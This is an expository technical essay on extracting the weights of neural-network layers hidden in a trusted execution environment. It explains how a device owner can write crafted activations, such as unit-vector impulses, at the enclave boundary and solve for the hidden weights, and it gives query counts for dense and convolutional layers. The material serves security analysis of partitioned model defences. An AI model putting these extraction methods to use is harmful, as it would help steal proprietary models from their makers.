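# Crafted activations as queries to an enclave-held segment of a neural network

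## How a shielded middle segment becomes something an attacker can query

The maker of a neural network may not trust the owner of the phone or server it runs on. The owner can read ordinary memory and copy the weights, the learned numbers that make the model valuable. One defence places part of the network in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the owner cannot read. The rest runs on ordinary hardware, usually a graphics processor (GPU). If the enclave holds a run of middle layers, the owner controls the input to those layers and, in the simplest version of the design, sees their output. That control might let the owner copy the hidden layers with fewer queries than someone who can only feed the model ordinary inputs.

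### Why only part of the network goes inside

Enclaves come in several forms. Intel's SGX protects part of one program's memory, AMD's SEV protects a whole virtual machine, and TrustZone, on Arm chips, runs a separate system beside the normal one. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious operating systems and people with physical access to the machine among the adversaries such hardware should keep out. An enclave can also prove what code it is running through remote attestation, which *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) describes as a digital signature over the enclave's code that a distant party checks with the manufacturer's public key.

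The obvious design runs the whole model inside the enclave, and the usual objection is that this is slow. Li and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 50 times. That figure goes back to Tramèr and Boneh, who reported that an unprotected GPU had at least 50 times the throughput of an SGX enclave running the same network. SGX processors then had 128 MB of protected memory and slowed down sharply when a program exceeded it, while VGG16, a standard image classifier, took about 550 MB. Running several threads in the enclave did not noticeably improve speed. The more lasting problem, described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), is that enclaves on a CPU lack a GPU's throughput for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation.

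The 50-fold figure is dated, though. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, cites TZ-LLM, which runs an entire language model under TrustZone and gives the protected side access to the phone's neural accelerator. TZ-LLM takes 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to produce its first token than unprotected inference. Some data-centre GPUs now have their own protected mode, but Li and colleagues put the price of one, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, over 15 times that of a consumer card. Splitting a model therefore makes the most sense on cheap hardware whose accelerator the enclave cannot protect.

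Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, found designs that shield a network's last layers, first layers, largest weights, non-linear operations, or middle layers. Their example of the middle-layer design is SOTER, which they set up to shield a randomly chosen 20 percent of the layers and disguise the weights of the others by multiplying them by a scalar. Random choice can scatter the shielded layers, but an attacker can query them even in the simpler case where they are consecutive.

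### One inference across two boundaries

For example, an enclave might hold layers five and six of a ten-layer image classifier. Layers one to four are the exposed prefix, p, layers five and six are the shielded segment, g, and layers seven to ten are the exposed suffix, s. Each layer passes an activation, which is an array of numbers (a tensor), to the next. The classifier's output for an input image x is s(g(p(x))).

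Given a photograph x, the GPU computes h = p(x) and passes h to the enclave. The enclave computes and returns g(h), and the GPU then computes s(g(h)), which gives a label such as "cat". The owner sees the photograph, h, g(h) and the label, and can read every weight in the prefix and suffix. Only the weights of layers five and six and the tensor passed between them are hidden from the owner.

The owner can also interfere, either by swapping the photograph or, more drastically, by skipping the prefix and writing an invented array in place of h. Unless the enclave runs some check, it processes that array like any other, because the computation of g does not depend on where h came from. Each evaluation of g on one tensor, with whatever output the attacker may see, counts as one query. Running the prefix or suffix alone does not count as a query.

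Li and colleagues describe this attacker in their survey of partitioned designs. The GPU's output is the enclave's input, so an adversary can modify it, watch how the enclave's response changes, and infer protected information from the difference. They mention zeroth-order optimisation, in which the attacker changes the input slightly and estimates slopes from the changes in the output. They add that an owner who sees the input and output of a single shielded convolution (a linear filter layer) can solve for its weights, and can use the same kind of input-output pairs to train an imitation of several layers. They give no query counts. Many designs add defences that the plain boundary lacks, either a mask (secret noise that the enclave adds to a tensor before it leaves) or checks on the GPU's work.

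This fits poorly with the aim of such designs, which Zhang and colleagues describe as limiting the attacker to a black box that returns only labels. All 24 Android applications they examined showed users only the label. That is good evidence of what applications display, but it does not limit an owner who reads GPU memory, where an exposed suffix leaves both g(h) and the final scores readable.

Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the enclave is secure. The same assumption applies here, so the attacker learns nothing from timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. This is a simplification: *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) cites an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that reads the on-off state of individual neurons from electromagnetic signals, which would let the attacker learn more from each query. The threat model's other assumption, that the attacker can observe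 or interfere with execution, is easier to justify. Huang and colleagues consider it practical when attackers instrument their own device, but a much stronger assumption when the device belongs to another user.

### Natural, reachable and crafted queries

An activation is natural if the exposed prefix produces it from a real input of the kind the model was built for, such as a photograph. It is reachable if the prefix produces it from any input, including an image of random static. A crafted activation is a tensor that the attacker writes directly at the enclave's input, whether or not any model input would produce it. A typical example is an array with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Every natural activation is reachable, and an attacker who can craft activations can also write any reachable one.

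Cryptographers make a similar distinction. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has some messages and their encrypted forms but did not choose the messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses them, often basing each choice on the previous answer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argue that copying a network through queries resembles a chosen-plaintext attack in which the weights correspond to the key. They add that cipher designers spent decades learning to resist such attacks, while nobody designs neural networks to resist them.

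Natural queries are close to known plaintext, although the attacker may still pick which photographs to run. Reachable queries are like chosen plaintext, except that the message must first pass through the prefix. Crafted queries remove that restriction. Carlini and colleagues' work gives a fair idea of how much this helps, since they attacked whole networks from the model's input. At the first layer, they could change one input coordinate at a time and read off ratios of weights. In deeper layers, they could no longer move a hidden activation along one chosen coordinate, and on average about half the neurons in a layer output zero, which hides the weights attached to them. They therefore had to reconstruct each neuron's weights from partial solutions.

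In the example, an owner who writes activations at the boundary can set layer five's input directly, as they could with the network's first layer. They can't do the same for layer six, because everything that reaches it has gone through layer five. The advantage should be greatest at the segment's first layer and shrink with depth.

Carlini and colleagues note three limits to the comparison with ciphers. A cipher counts as broken once an attacker can distinguish it from a random function, but stealing a model requires recovering its parameters. Networks usually turn a large input into a few scores, so many inputs share an output. Networks also compute with rounded real numbers, while ciphers use exact arithmetic. The limit on output size mostly doesn't apply to a middle segment, because its output g(h) can be as wide as its input h, but the rounding remains.

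### What counts as a copy

The attacker's copy of the segment g is the surrogate, ĝ. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines fidelity as the probability that the copy and the original agree, over a chosen distribution of inputs and under a chosen measure of agreement. For the segment, on-distribution fidelity means that ĝ closely matches g on natural activations, regardless of its behavior on other inputs.

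Functional equivalence asks for agreement over a whole stated set of inputs. Carlini and colleagues give a definition with room for error, which for a segment reads

Pr over h in S of [ |ĝ(h) − g(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here S is the set of activations, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, and δ is the share of S on which the copy's error may exceed ε. Setting δ to zero makes ε a worst-case bound. The choice of S matters because equivalence over the reachable activations is a much weaker claim than equivalence over every tensor the enclave accepts.

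Parameter recovery goes after the weights themselves, and queries can never pin those down completely. Suppose the segment has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero:

g(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, describe two changes that leave such a function intact. The first reorders the hidden neurons by shuffling the rows of W₁ and the entries of b₁, then shuffling the columns of W₂ to match. The second multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any a > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by a, which works because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(3h₁ − h₂ + 1) and has outgoing weight 4 contributes the same amount as one that computes ReLU(6h₁ − 2h₂ + 2) and has outgoing weight 2. The identity fails for negative a, so an attacker has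 to find each neuron's sign.

Parameter recovery therefore means recovering the parameters up to changes that preserve the function. Hidden ReLU neurons can always be reordered and rescaled, but *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some networks allow further changes, and that such networks occur with positive probability. In a partitioned model, the exposed layers fix the order and scale of the entries of h and g(h), so only neurons strictly inside the segment can be reordered or rescaled, and a one-layer segment has no such neurons.

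Recovering the parameters exactly gives functional equivalence everywhere, and equivalence over a set that contains the natural activations gives on-distribution fidelity. Neither implication holds in reverse. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of a clothing-image classifier on the same set of answers, varying only the randomness of training. The copies agreed on 93.4 percent of test images but on only 60.2 percent of uniformly random inputs. These were whole classifiers compared by label, so the numbers do not transfer to a segment, but they show that a good match on real data does not guarantee a good match elsewhere.

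Suppose every natural activation is perpendicular to some direction u. Adding any multiple of u to a row of W₁ then changes no output on natural data, a freedom that *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls input-nullspace invariance. No number of natural queries can distinguish the altered weights from the originals, but one crafted activation with a component along u may be enough. Crafted activations can therefore be necessary for recovering the parameters, as well as more efficient. The weights along u do not matter if the attacker only wants to match the segment's outputs on natural data.

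### When two query counts are comparable

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how closely the copy must match the original, and on which inputs. For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, Carlini and colleagues report about 3.0 million queries for their attack and about 1.2 million for the earlier one by Jagielski and colleagues. The copy from the earlier attack had a worst-case error of about 34, against less than a ten-millionth for the later one. If the copy only has to agree with the original on inputs from the usual data distribution, far fewer queries can be enough. Jagielski and colleagues matched a classifier of house-number photographs on 96.4 percent of test labels after 250 queries, with the help of about 73,000 unlabelled images.

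At the other extreme, Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some small networks, extracting a functionally equivalent copy is infeasible even when the attacker can choose every input. They use 3k neurons to build a function that is zero except on a tiny fraction of the input space. Finding that fraction takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit inputs and k = 10, that is about 2⁸⁰ queries. Trained networks need not look like this, but a general claim that extraction takes few queries must exclude such cases.

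How much an owner can learn from each query also depends on the visible output. A label drawn from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits. A boundary tensor of 512 numbers at 16 bits each can carry up to 8,192 bits, though neighbouring entries may repeat one another. Repeated information can still be useful. Abad and colleagues combine all the output components to estimate a neuron's weights more accurately than a single component allows, without extra queries. A query count from an experiment with one visible score may therefore overstate how many queries an owner needs when the whole of g(h) is readable.

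Low numerical precision can make these attacks harder. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic, and even there a basic version of their attack left errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer and 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to prevent recovery of the third until they added a refinement step. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so a change of one millionth is rounded away before the enclave computes anything. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* gives low precision as one reason why these attacks do not apply to its own 16-bit convolutional models, along with the models' size and architecture. This argument is based on the attacks' assumptions rather than on an attempt that failed. Abad and colleagues ran their estimator at 64, 32 and 16 bits, and saw the clearest gains over a single-output method at 32.

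## Which activations can occur: nonnegativity, reachable sets and the activation manifold

Crafted activations can save queries only if they go where the prefix's own activations do not, or get there more cheaply. That depends on how much of the space the exposed prefix already covers. Suppose the segment takes d numbers as input, and write N for the natural activations and R for the reachable ones. If the prefix ends in a ReLU, no entry it produces is negative, so N and R both lie in the nonnegative orthant, which is the set of tensors whose entries are all zero or more. In two dimensions the orthant is the upper right quarter of the plane. The sets nest:

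N ⊆ R ⊆ nonnegative orthant ⊆ ℝᵈ.

Crafted activations add to R the combinations of nonnegative numbers that no image produces, and then negative numbers as well.

### A ReLU on either side of the boundary

Designers can cut a network just before or just after a ReLU, and this choice determines whether a probe's negative entries can reach the hidden weights. If the ReLU is the first operation inside the enclave, it replaces every negative entry with zero, so the probes (3, 0), (3, −1) and (3, −50) give the same output. Under this design the prefix sends signed numbers in normal use, but the hidden weights are applied only to the clipped values, so the owner gains nothing by probing outside the nonnegative orthant.

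If the ReLU runs outside the enclave and the segment begins with a linear layer Wh + b, the prefix never sends an h with negative entries. If a crafted h has them, the enclave multiplies them by the weights like any others, and its output depends on them.

The same clipping occurred in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026). Neurons in a spiking network exchange brief pulses, and the networks in this study turned each pixel into random pulses with a probability equal to its brightness. A probability can't be negative, so the encoder set negative pixel values to zero. The attacks built queries from values between −1 and 1. On handwritten digits and clothing images, whose real pixels run from 0 to 1, the attacker's ordinary surrogate therefore trained on negative values that the target never processed.

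On random inputs, surrogates agreed with the spiking targets 38 percent less often than with ordinary networks. Clipping probably explains little of this difference, because correcting for randomness in the targets' outputs reduced it to 8 percent. An attacker who knows about the clipping can also remove the mismatch by clipping the surrogate's inputs in the same way.

### What nonnegativity hides

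Restricting the owner to the nonnegative orthant does not by itself protect a linear layer. The orthant contains zero and the d unit vectors e₁ to e_d, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Querying the layer at zero gives b, and querying it at eᵢ gives b plus the i-th column of W, so these d + 1 probes reveal every weight and bias. More generally, the values of an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) on any small ball determine it everywhere, and the orthant contains such balls. Noise and the choice of probes still affect how accurately the owner can recover the map.

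ReLU neurons are different because they have a threshold to find. A neuron that computes ReLU(w·h + b) switches where w·h + b = 0, and Abad and colleagues call the set of such points in the layer's own input space the neuron's critical hyperplane. If the weights and bias are all zero or more, the sum is never negative on the nonnegative orthant, so the neuron is always on. If they are all zero or less, it is always off. Any other neuron's hyperplane passes through the orthant, because some nonnegative activation makes the sum positive and another makes it negative.

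The neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1) returns h₁ + h₂ + 1 for every nonnegative h, so it looks like a linear function on those inputs. Its threshold is the line h₁ + h₂ = −1, which lies outside the nonnegative orthant, so only a probe with a negative coordinate can reveal it. At (−0.5, 0) the neuron returns 0.5, as the linear formula predicts, but at (−2, 0) it returns 0, where the formula gives −1.

Whether probes can include negative entries matters to an owner who wants the weights. Suppose the segment adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(h₁ + 1) and ReLU(h₂ + 1). When h₁ and h₂ are nonnegative, the sum is h₁ + h₂ + 2, which a single neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 2) also computes. The two designs therefore give the same output on every nonnegative probe, but on (−3, 0) the pair returns 1 and the single neuron returns 0. An owner who only wants a working copy can use either design, because the prefix never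 produces a negative entry. The copy can also leave out always-off neurons.

Neurons that stay on or off across the whole orthant should be rare in wide layers, because all of a neuron's weights would need to have the same sign. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and if each sign were random and independent, with even odds, they would all agree with probability 2⁻⁵⁷⁵. The signs of trained weights are not random in this way, but agreement among all 576 is still a strict requirement.

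Some neurons never switch on or off over the smaller set of activations that an attacker can reach through a prefix, and these are a more practical problem. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) identifies "persistent neurons", which are always active, in networks trained on handwritten digits and clothing images. With random Gaussian inputs, switching some of them off would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth. They also cause errors in the recovery of deeper layers, even with perfect arithmetic. The attacker in that paper sees only labels, but this does not affect whether an input can switch a neuron. If such a neuron were in the segment's first linear layer, an owner could switch it off by writing a large enough number, of the right sign, into one activation entry to which the neuron gives a nonzero weight.

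Other neurons return zero on natural data but are easy to activate with nonnegative probes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The neuron returns zero for all four of their natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). They then add the difference between two class averages to (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron returns 0.5. That output is positive only because of the negative entry, but the crafted activation (1, 1, 0, 0) has no negative entries and makes the neuron return 2.

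### How much of the space the prefix can reach

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a Lipschitz map cannot increase the dimension of a set. The dimension of a set near a point is, roughly, the number of independent directions in which the set extends from there. A map is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling and common normalisation layers are all Lipschitz. The reachable set therefore cannot have more dimensions than the model has inputs, or than the narrowest layer in the prefix has entries.

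VGG16 takes an image of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, and its first layer outputs 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264. Small changes to the image can therefore move the first layer's activation in at most 150,528 independent directions, or 4.7 percent of its dimensions. The limit is looser in later layers, where pooling has shrunk the tensors.

| Place of the cut in VGG16 | Entries in the activation | Most dimensions R can have | Share |
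|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 3,211,264 | 150,528 | 4.7% |
| After the second pooling | 401,408 | 150,528 | 37.5% |
| After the third pooling | 200,704 | 150,528 | 75% |
| After the fourth pooling | 100,352 | 100,352 | 100% |
| After the last pooling | 25,088 | 25,088 | 100% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true ones may be much lower. A ReLU neuron whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when the image changes slightly, so the activation cannot move along that neuron's coordinate. If half of the 25,088 entries after the last pooling were zero in this way for some photograph, small changes to the photograph could move the activation in at most 12,544 independent directions.

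Carlini and colleagues met the same limit when they needed inputs that would produce chosen hidden activations. They call a network sufficiently contractive if every small enough hidden activation is produced by some input. They say this requires each layer to be no wider than the one before, though meeting that condition does not guarantee it. VGG16 fails the width condition because its first layer is 21 times as wide as its input.

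Crafting activations therefore has the clearest advantage over feeding the model odd images when the cut comes early. If the cut comes after the last pooling, some image may produce nearly the activation the owner wants. The owner can search for that image using only the exposed prefix, which requires computation but no queries to the enclave.

### Local dimension and linear span

Reachable activations can identify a linear layer even if they form a low-dimensional set. Identification depends on the set's span, which is the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains it. A circle is one-dimensional, because a point on it can move only forwards or backwards, but it spans a plane. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the circle to explain this distinction and also shows how ReLU widens a span. Points on a line can span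 two dimensions after a linear layer and a ReLU.

For example, suppose a prefix takes one number t and outputs (ReLU(t), ReLU(−t)). The reachable set is a line bent at the origin. The inputs 0, 1 and −1 produce (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those three queries identify any affine map on two entries, so crafted activations would add no information about such a map.

The owner learns much less from the bent line about the neuron ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5). Along the first arm, where h₂ is zero, the neuron switches on at h₁ = 0.5 and the owner can measure the weight on h₁. Along the second arm, where h₁ is zero, the neuron never switches on, so its weight on h₂ could be any negative number without changing a reachable output. The crafted activation (2, 1) has no negative entry, and its output of 0.5 shows that the weight is −1. Activations that span the space are enough for a linear segment, but a ReLU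 segment also requires activations in regions where each weight affects the output.

Natural activations appear to lie on curved sets. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface, or manifold, to a language model's activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations between points on the surface gave outputs like those of the unedited model when the path followed the surface, but outputs far from those when the path was a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for next-token predictions.

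Recombining natural activations in simple ways can therefore produce crafted activations. Grant and colleagues prove a version of this for swapping coordinates. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can produce a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. Swaps are guaranteed to stay within the set of natural activations only if that set is a box aligned with the axes.

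### Measurements of how activations spread

*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) estimated the dimension of activations in image classifiers at around ten, in layers with thousands of neurons. If natural data spanned only that many directions, natural queries would leave nearly all of a segment's weights undetermined.

Schulte and Rügamer give good reasons not to read such numbers that way. The usual estimators compare the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional set, the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest, so a ratio close to one yields a high estimate. Schulte and Rügamer show that these estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high. Their theorem also rules out a rise in the true dimension through the early layers, yet the estimates rise there in almost every network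 studied, so the estimators must be responding to something else.

Their evidence suggests that it is how evenly the variation is distributed across directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) splits the variance of a set of activations among perpendicular directions. The dimension estimates rose and fell with the entropy of that split, in both language and vision models. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) turns this entropy into an effective dimension. If direction i has a share rᵢ of the variance, then

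effective dimension = exp(−Σ rᵢ log rᵢ).

When k directions share the variance equally, the effective dimension is k. If one direction has half of the variance and 100 others have 0.5 percent each, the effective dimension is 20, even though the activations span 101 directions. Natural queries still carry information about the weak directions, but with a smaller signal. A low effective dimension therefore suggests that natural queries will be inefficient, but does not show that they will fail.

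### Signed activations and discarded scale in transformers

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each block adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream. The entries of this sum can have either sign, so at most boundaries between blocks, activations are not confined to the nonnegative orthant and probes with negative entries are not unusual.

The restriction comes from normalisation instead. Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each computation, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries:

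RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / √(mean(h²) + ε).

The γᵢ are learned weights and ε is a tiny constant. Doubling h doubles the numerator and, apart from ε, the denominator, so the result hardly changes. In a stream of 4,096 entries, a probe whose only nonzero entry is 10 and one whose only nonzero entry is 1,000 both become about 64 at that position, before the multiplication by γᵢ. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change its output either.

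If the segment is a single normalised computation, the owner therefore learns almost nothing new from repeating a probe at a different size. The residual stream adds h at its full size to the computation's output, but the owner already knows h and can subtract it, leaving a result that depends only on the probe's direction.

Scale still matters in longer segments. If F₁(h) is the first computation's result, the second one receives ch + F₁(h) when the owner multiplies the probe by c. When c is large, F₁(h) is a small part of the sum, so the owner controls the second computation's normalised input almost directly. This would undo some of the protection that depth gives in exact arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the results that the owner wants to read would soon be lost to rounding when added to the large ch. The designer can also place the cut after the normalisation, so that it runs outside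 the enclave. The owner then writes the normalised activation directly and controls the scale again.

Natural activations vary much more in direction in some settings than in others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared activations at the same positions in Google's Gemma 3 across 3,000 trials. The middle 90 percent of pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.997 and 1, so they pointed within about 4.5 degrees of each other, and their lengths differed by about 10 percent. A crafted activation can point in any direction, so crafting would allow far more variety at such a position. Schulte and Rügamer found more natural variation when they compared the last hidden states of different prompts, with average similarities of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in a Pythia model.

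The activations reachable from text are also isolated points, because there are finitely many prompts of a given length. Schulte and Rügamer therefore conclude that the hidden states have dimension zero. Dimension and span differ sharply here, since 4,097 isolated points can be enough to identify an affine map on 4,096 entries.

A crafted activation will almost never match a reachable one exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove this for activations edited by adding a vector, whether the vector is random or the difference between two averages. The proof assumes randomly initialised weights followed by ordinary training, exact arithmetic, and smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

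Mishra and colleagues also tested three small language models. A search that tries every token in turn recovered the original prompts from unedited activations, but failed at the first token for every edited one. The nearest match was usually still the original prompt. The proof establishes only that edited activations miss every reachable point, so they may still lie close to one. The paper leaves near matches to future work. They matter here because a reachable activation close to a crafted one may serve an attacker almost as well.

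### How networks respond to unfamiliar activations

The owner learns something from a crafted activation only if the visible output changes measurably, and trained language models often damp small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated between two prompts' activations after the first layer and tracked the model's output. The output barely changed within large regions but changed quickly at the boundaries between them. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and in OLMo-7B, an open language model, the boundaries grew sharper with training. A path between two prompts usually crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign along it. Much of the structure that parameter recovery depends on can therefore change with little effect on the output.

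The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in six language models while keeping their length fixed. They rotated them towards random directions and towards directions taken from contrasts between prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They mostly edited the second layer and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the gender and wealth directions changed the later activation more than random ones did for at least 63 percent of starting points, at every angle. When they first measured the effect on next-token predictions, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive.

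They also tested whether the model is more sensitive to single meaningful directions than to mixtures of two. They modelled the response as a sum of each direction's contribution raised to a power p, where p = 2 means that no direction is special. They found that p was about 2.3 for contrast directions and about 2 for random ones. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to rotate the activation about 5 percent further than either direction alone to have the same effect. This difference is consistent across models but small, and the 70-fold range matters far more when choosing probes.

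*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a related result by Gurnee on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned components. Replacing an early activation with its imperfect reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

Random crafted activations may therefore be poor probes for an owner who can see only the end of a long network, since much of their effect fades before it gets there. The evidence for this is weaker when the segment is short and its output is readable. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose layers far apart because earlier work had found that damping increases with the distance between the edit and the measurement. An owner who writes h and reads g(h) two layers later may find much less damping.

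## Copying a linear segment: counting equations and controlling error

Li and colleagues note that an owner can solve for the weights when the enclave shields only a single convolution, but few designs do this. Most designs in their survey that split a model at several points keep the non-linear layers inside the enclave and send the linear ones to the GPU. The linear case is still the easiest to analyse, and it separates two ways crafted activations might help. They might reduce the number of queries the owner needs in exact arithmetic, or make the copy more accurate when the enclave rounds its outputs.

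### Counting queries for a dense layer

A dense layer computes g(h) = Wh + b, and every output depends on every input. With d inputs, each output has d weights and one bias, which makes d + 1 unknowns. A query gives one equation for each output,

w·h + b = y,

where w is that output's row of W and y is the number the owner reads. One query serves all the outputs at once, so a layer with 10 outputs takes as many queries as a layer with 10,000.

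The owner needs at least d + 1 queries, because fewer equations than unknowns leave some combination of weights undetermined. Exactly d + 1 are enough if the activations are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the affine span of the others. If they all lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, the owner can't determine the component of the weights perpendicular to it, as in the earlier example of input-nullspace invariance.

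This argument works equally well for natural and crafted activations. Carlini and colleagues note that any independent inputs work for a network with no hidden layer, so in exact arithmetic the unit-vector probes described earlier do not reduce the number of queries needed once the natural activations span the space. If the natural activations span only a k-dimensional affine subspace, k + 1 natural queries are enough to match the layer on all natural activations.

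A random set of natural activations can still miss part of the space. Suppose one entry after a ReLU is zero in 999 of every 1,000 natural activations. The probability that it is zero in all 513 random natural queries is 0.999⁵¹³, or about 60 percent, and in that case the owner learns nothing about its weights. A single impulse (a tensor with one nonzero entry) would reveal them once the owner knows the bias. The owner could also use the prefix to find a photograph that activates the entry.

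The d + 1 count has worked in practice on small models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) applied it to logistic regression, which passes w·h + b through a fixed S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Inverting this curve gives a linear equation. Across the paper's two-class datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested. No query depended on an earlier answer, so the attacker could send them all in one batch.

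*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation-solving attacks need 1 to 4 queries per parameter and that the inputs need not be real or meaningful. Queries per parameter is a misleading unit for a segment with a wide visible output, because each query gives one equation per output. A dense layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,656 parameters, but 513 queries determine all of them, or one query per 512 parameters.

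Even a whole classifier can sometimes be copied with fewer queries than it has parameters. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* copied a five-class model with 105 inputs and 530 parameters perfectly with 530 queries. With 265 queries, the smallest number tried, the copy matched 99.96 percent of test labels. Differences between the logarithms of the model's class probabilities are linear in the input, so 106 independent queries would be enough in exact arithmetic.

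### Why a convolution takes only a few queries

Carlini and colleagues point out that a convolution is a matrix product and therefore a special case of a dense layer. Unlike a general dense layer, a convolution applies the same weights at every position of the image, so one query gives many equations in the same unknowns.

For example, a layer might take 64 channels of 14 × 14 values and apply 3 × 3 filters, with zero padding that keeps the output maps at 14 × 14. Each filter has 9 × 64 = 576 weights and one bias, or 577 unknowns. Each query gives 196 equations per filter, one for each output value, so two queries give 392, which is too few, and three give 588. The owner therefore needs at least three queries, however many filters the layer has. Three random tensors should be enough, because nothing in the layer's structure forces their equations to repeat one another.

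With a fourth query, the owner can read the weights directly. An impulse in one channel affects only a 3 × 3 block of the output, and the nine values in that block are the filter's nine weights for that channel, each plus the bias. Sixteen such blocks fit into a 14 × 14 map without overlapping, so the owner can put impulses in 16 different channels, one per block, and read 144 weights of every filter from one query. The 52 output positions outside the blocks contain only the bias. Four queries cover all 64 channels. Since impulses can be positive, a ReLU at the boundary does not prevent this.

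Because the weights are shared, natural activations from three photographs also give 588 equations, which the owner can solve exactly if 577 are independent. Neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike, so the equations are similar, but not necessarily dependent. A channel that stays at zero in all the photographs would be a bigger problem, because the owner could not recover the nine weights that each filter applies to it.

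The same arithmetic gives the following counts for other layers. The second and fourth have the dimensions of layers in VGG16.

| Layer | Unknowns per output channel | Equations per query | Fewest queries | Queries with impulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution, 64 channels, 14 × 14 map | 577 | 196 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 × 3 convolution, 512 channels, 14 × 14 map | 4,609 | 196 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 × 1 convolution, 64 channels, 14 × 14 map | 65 | 196 | 1 | 1 |
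| Dense layer, 25,088 inputs | 25,089 | 1 | 25,089 | 25,089 |

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who makes fewer queries than 1 percent of the number of training examples. VGG16 is usually trained on about 1.28 million images, so the limit would be about 12,800 queries. That is hundreds of times the number needed to copy the convolutions, but only about half the number needed to copy the dense layer.

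These counts assume that the owner knows the filter size and how the filter moves across the map. An owner who treated the 64-channel convolution as an unknown dense layer would need 12,545 queries. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can work out the architecture, or an equivalent one, from the exposed layers and the model's outputs.

Transformers also share weights, because they apply the same matrix at every position in a text. If a shielded matrix takes 4,096 numbers per position, one query on a text of 4,097 tokens can give enough equations to solve for it. Natural text works if the activations at those positions are affinely independent.

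Two consecutive linear layers with no non-linearity between them also act as one linear layer. The owner can find the combined matrix W₂W₁ with the same d + 1 queries, which gives a functionally equivalent copy. The owner cannot recover W₁ and W₂ separately from any queries, because multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

### How rounding changes the comparison

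When the enclave rounds its outputs, some sets of d + 1 queries give much more accurate weights than others. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can change a number between 1 and 2 by about 0.0005. Suppose the owner queries two activations that differ in only one entry, by 0.01, and both outputs are between 1 and 2. The weight on that entry is the difference between the outputs divided by 0.01, so rounding both outputs can change the calculated weight by as much as 0.1. If the activations differed by 1 instead, and the outputs stayed in the same range, the error would be at most 0.001.

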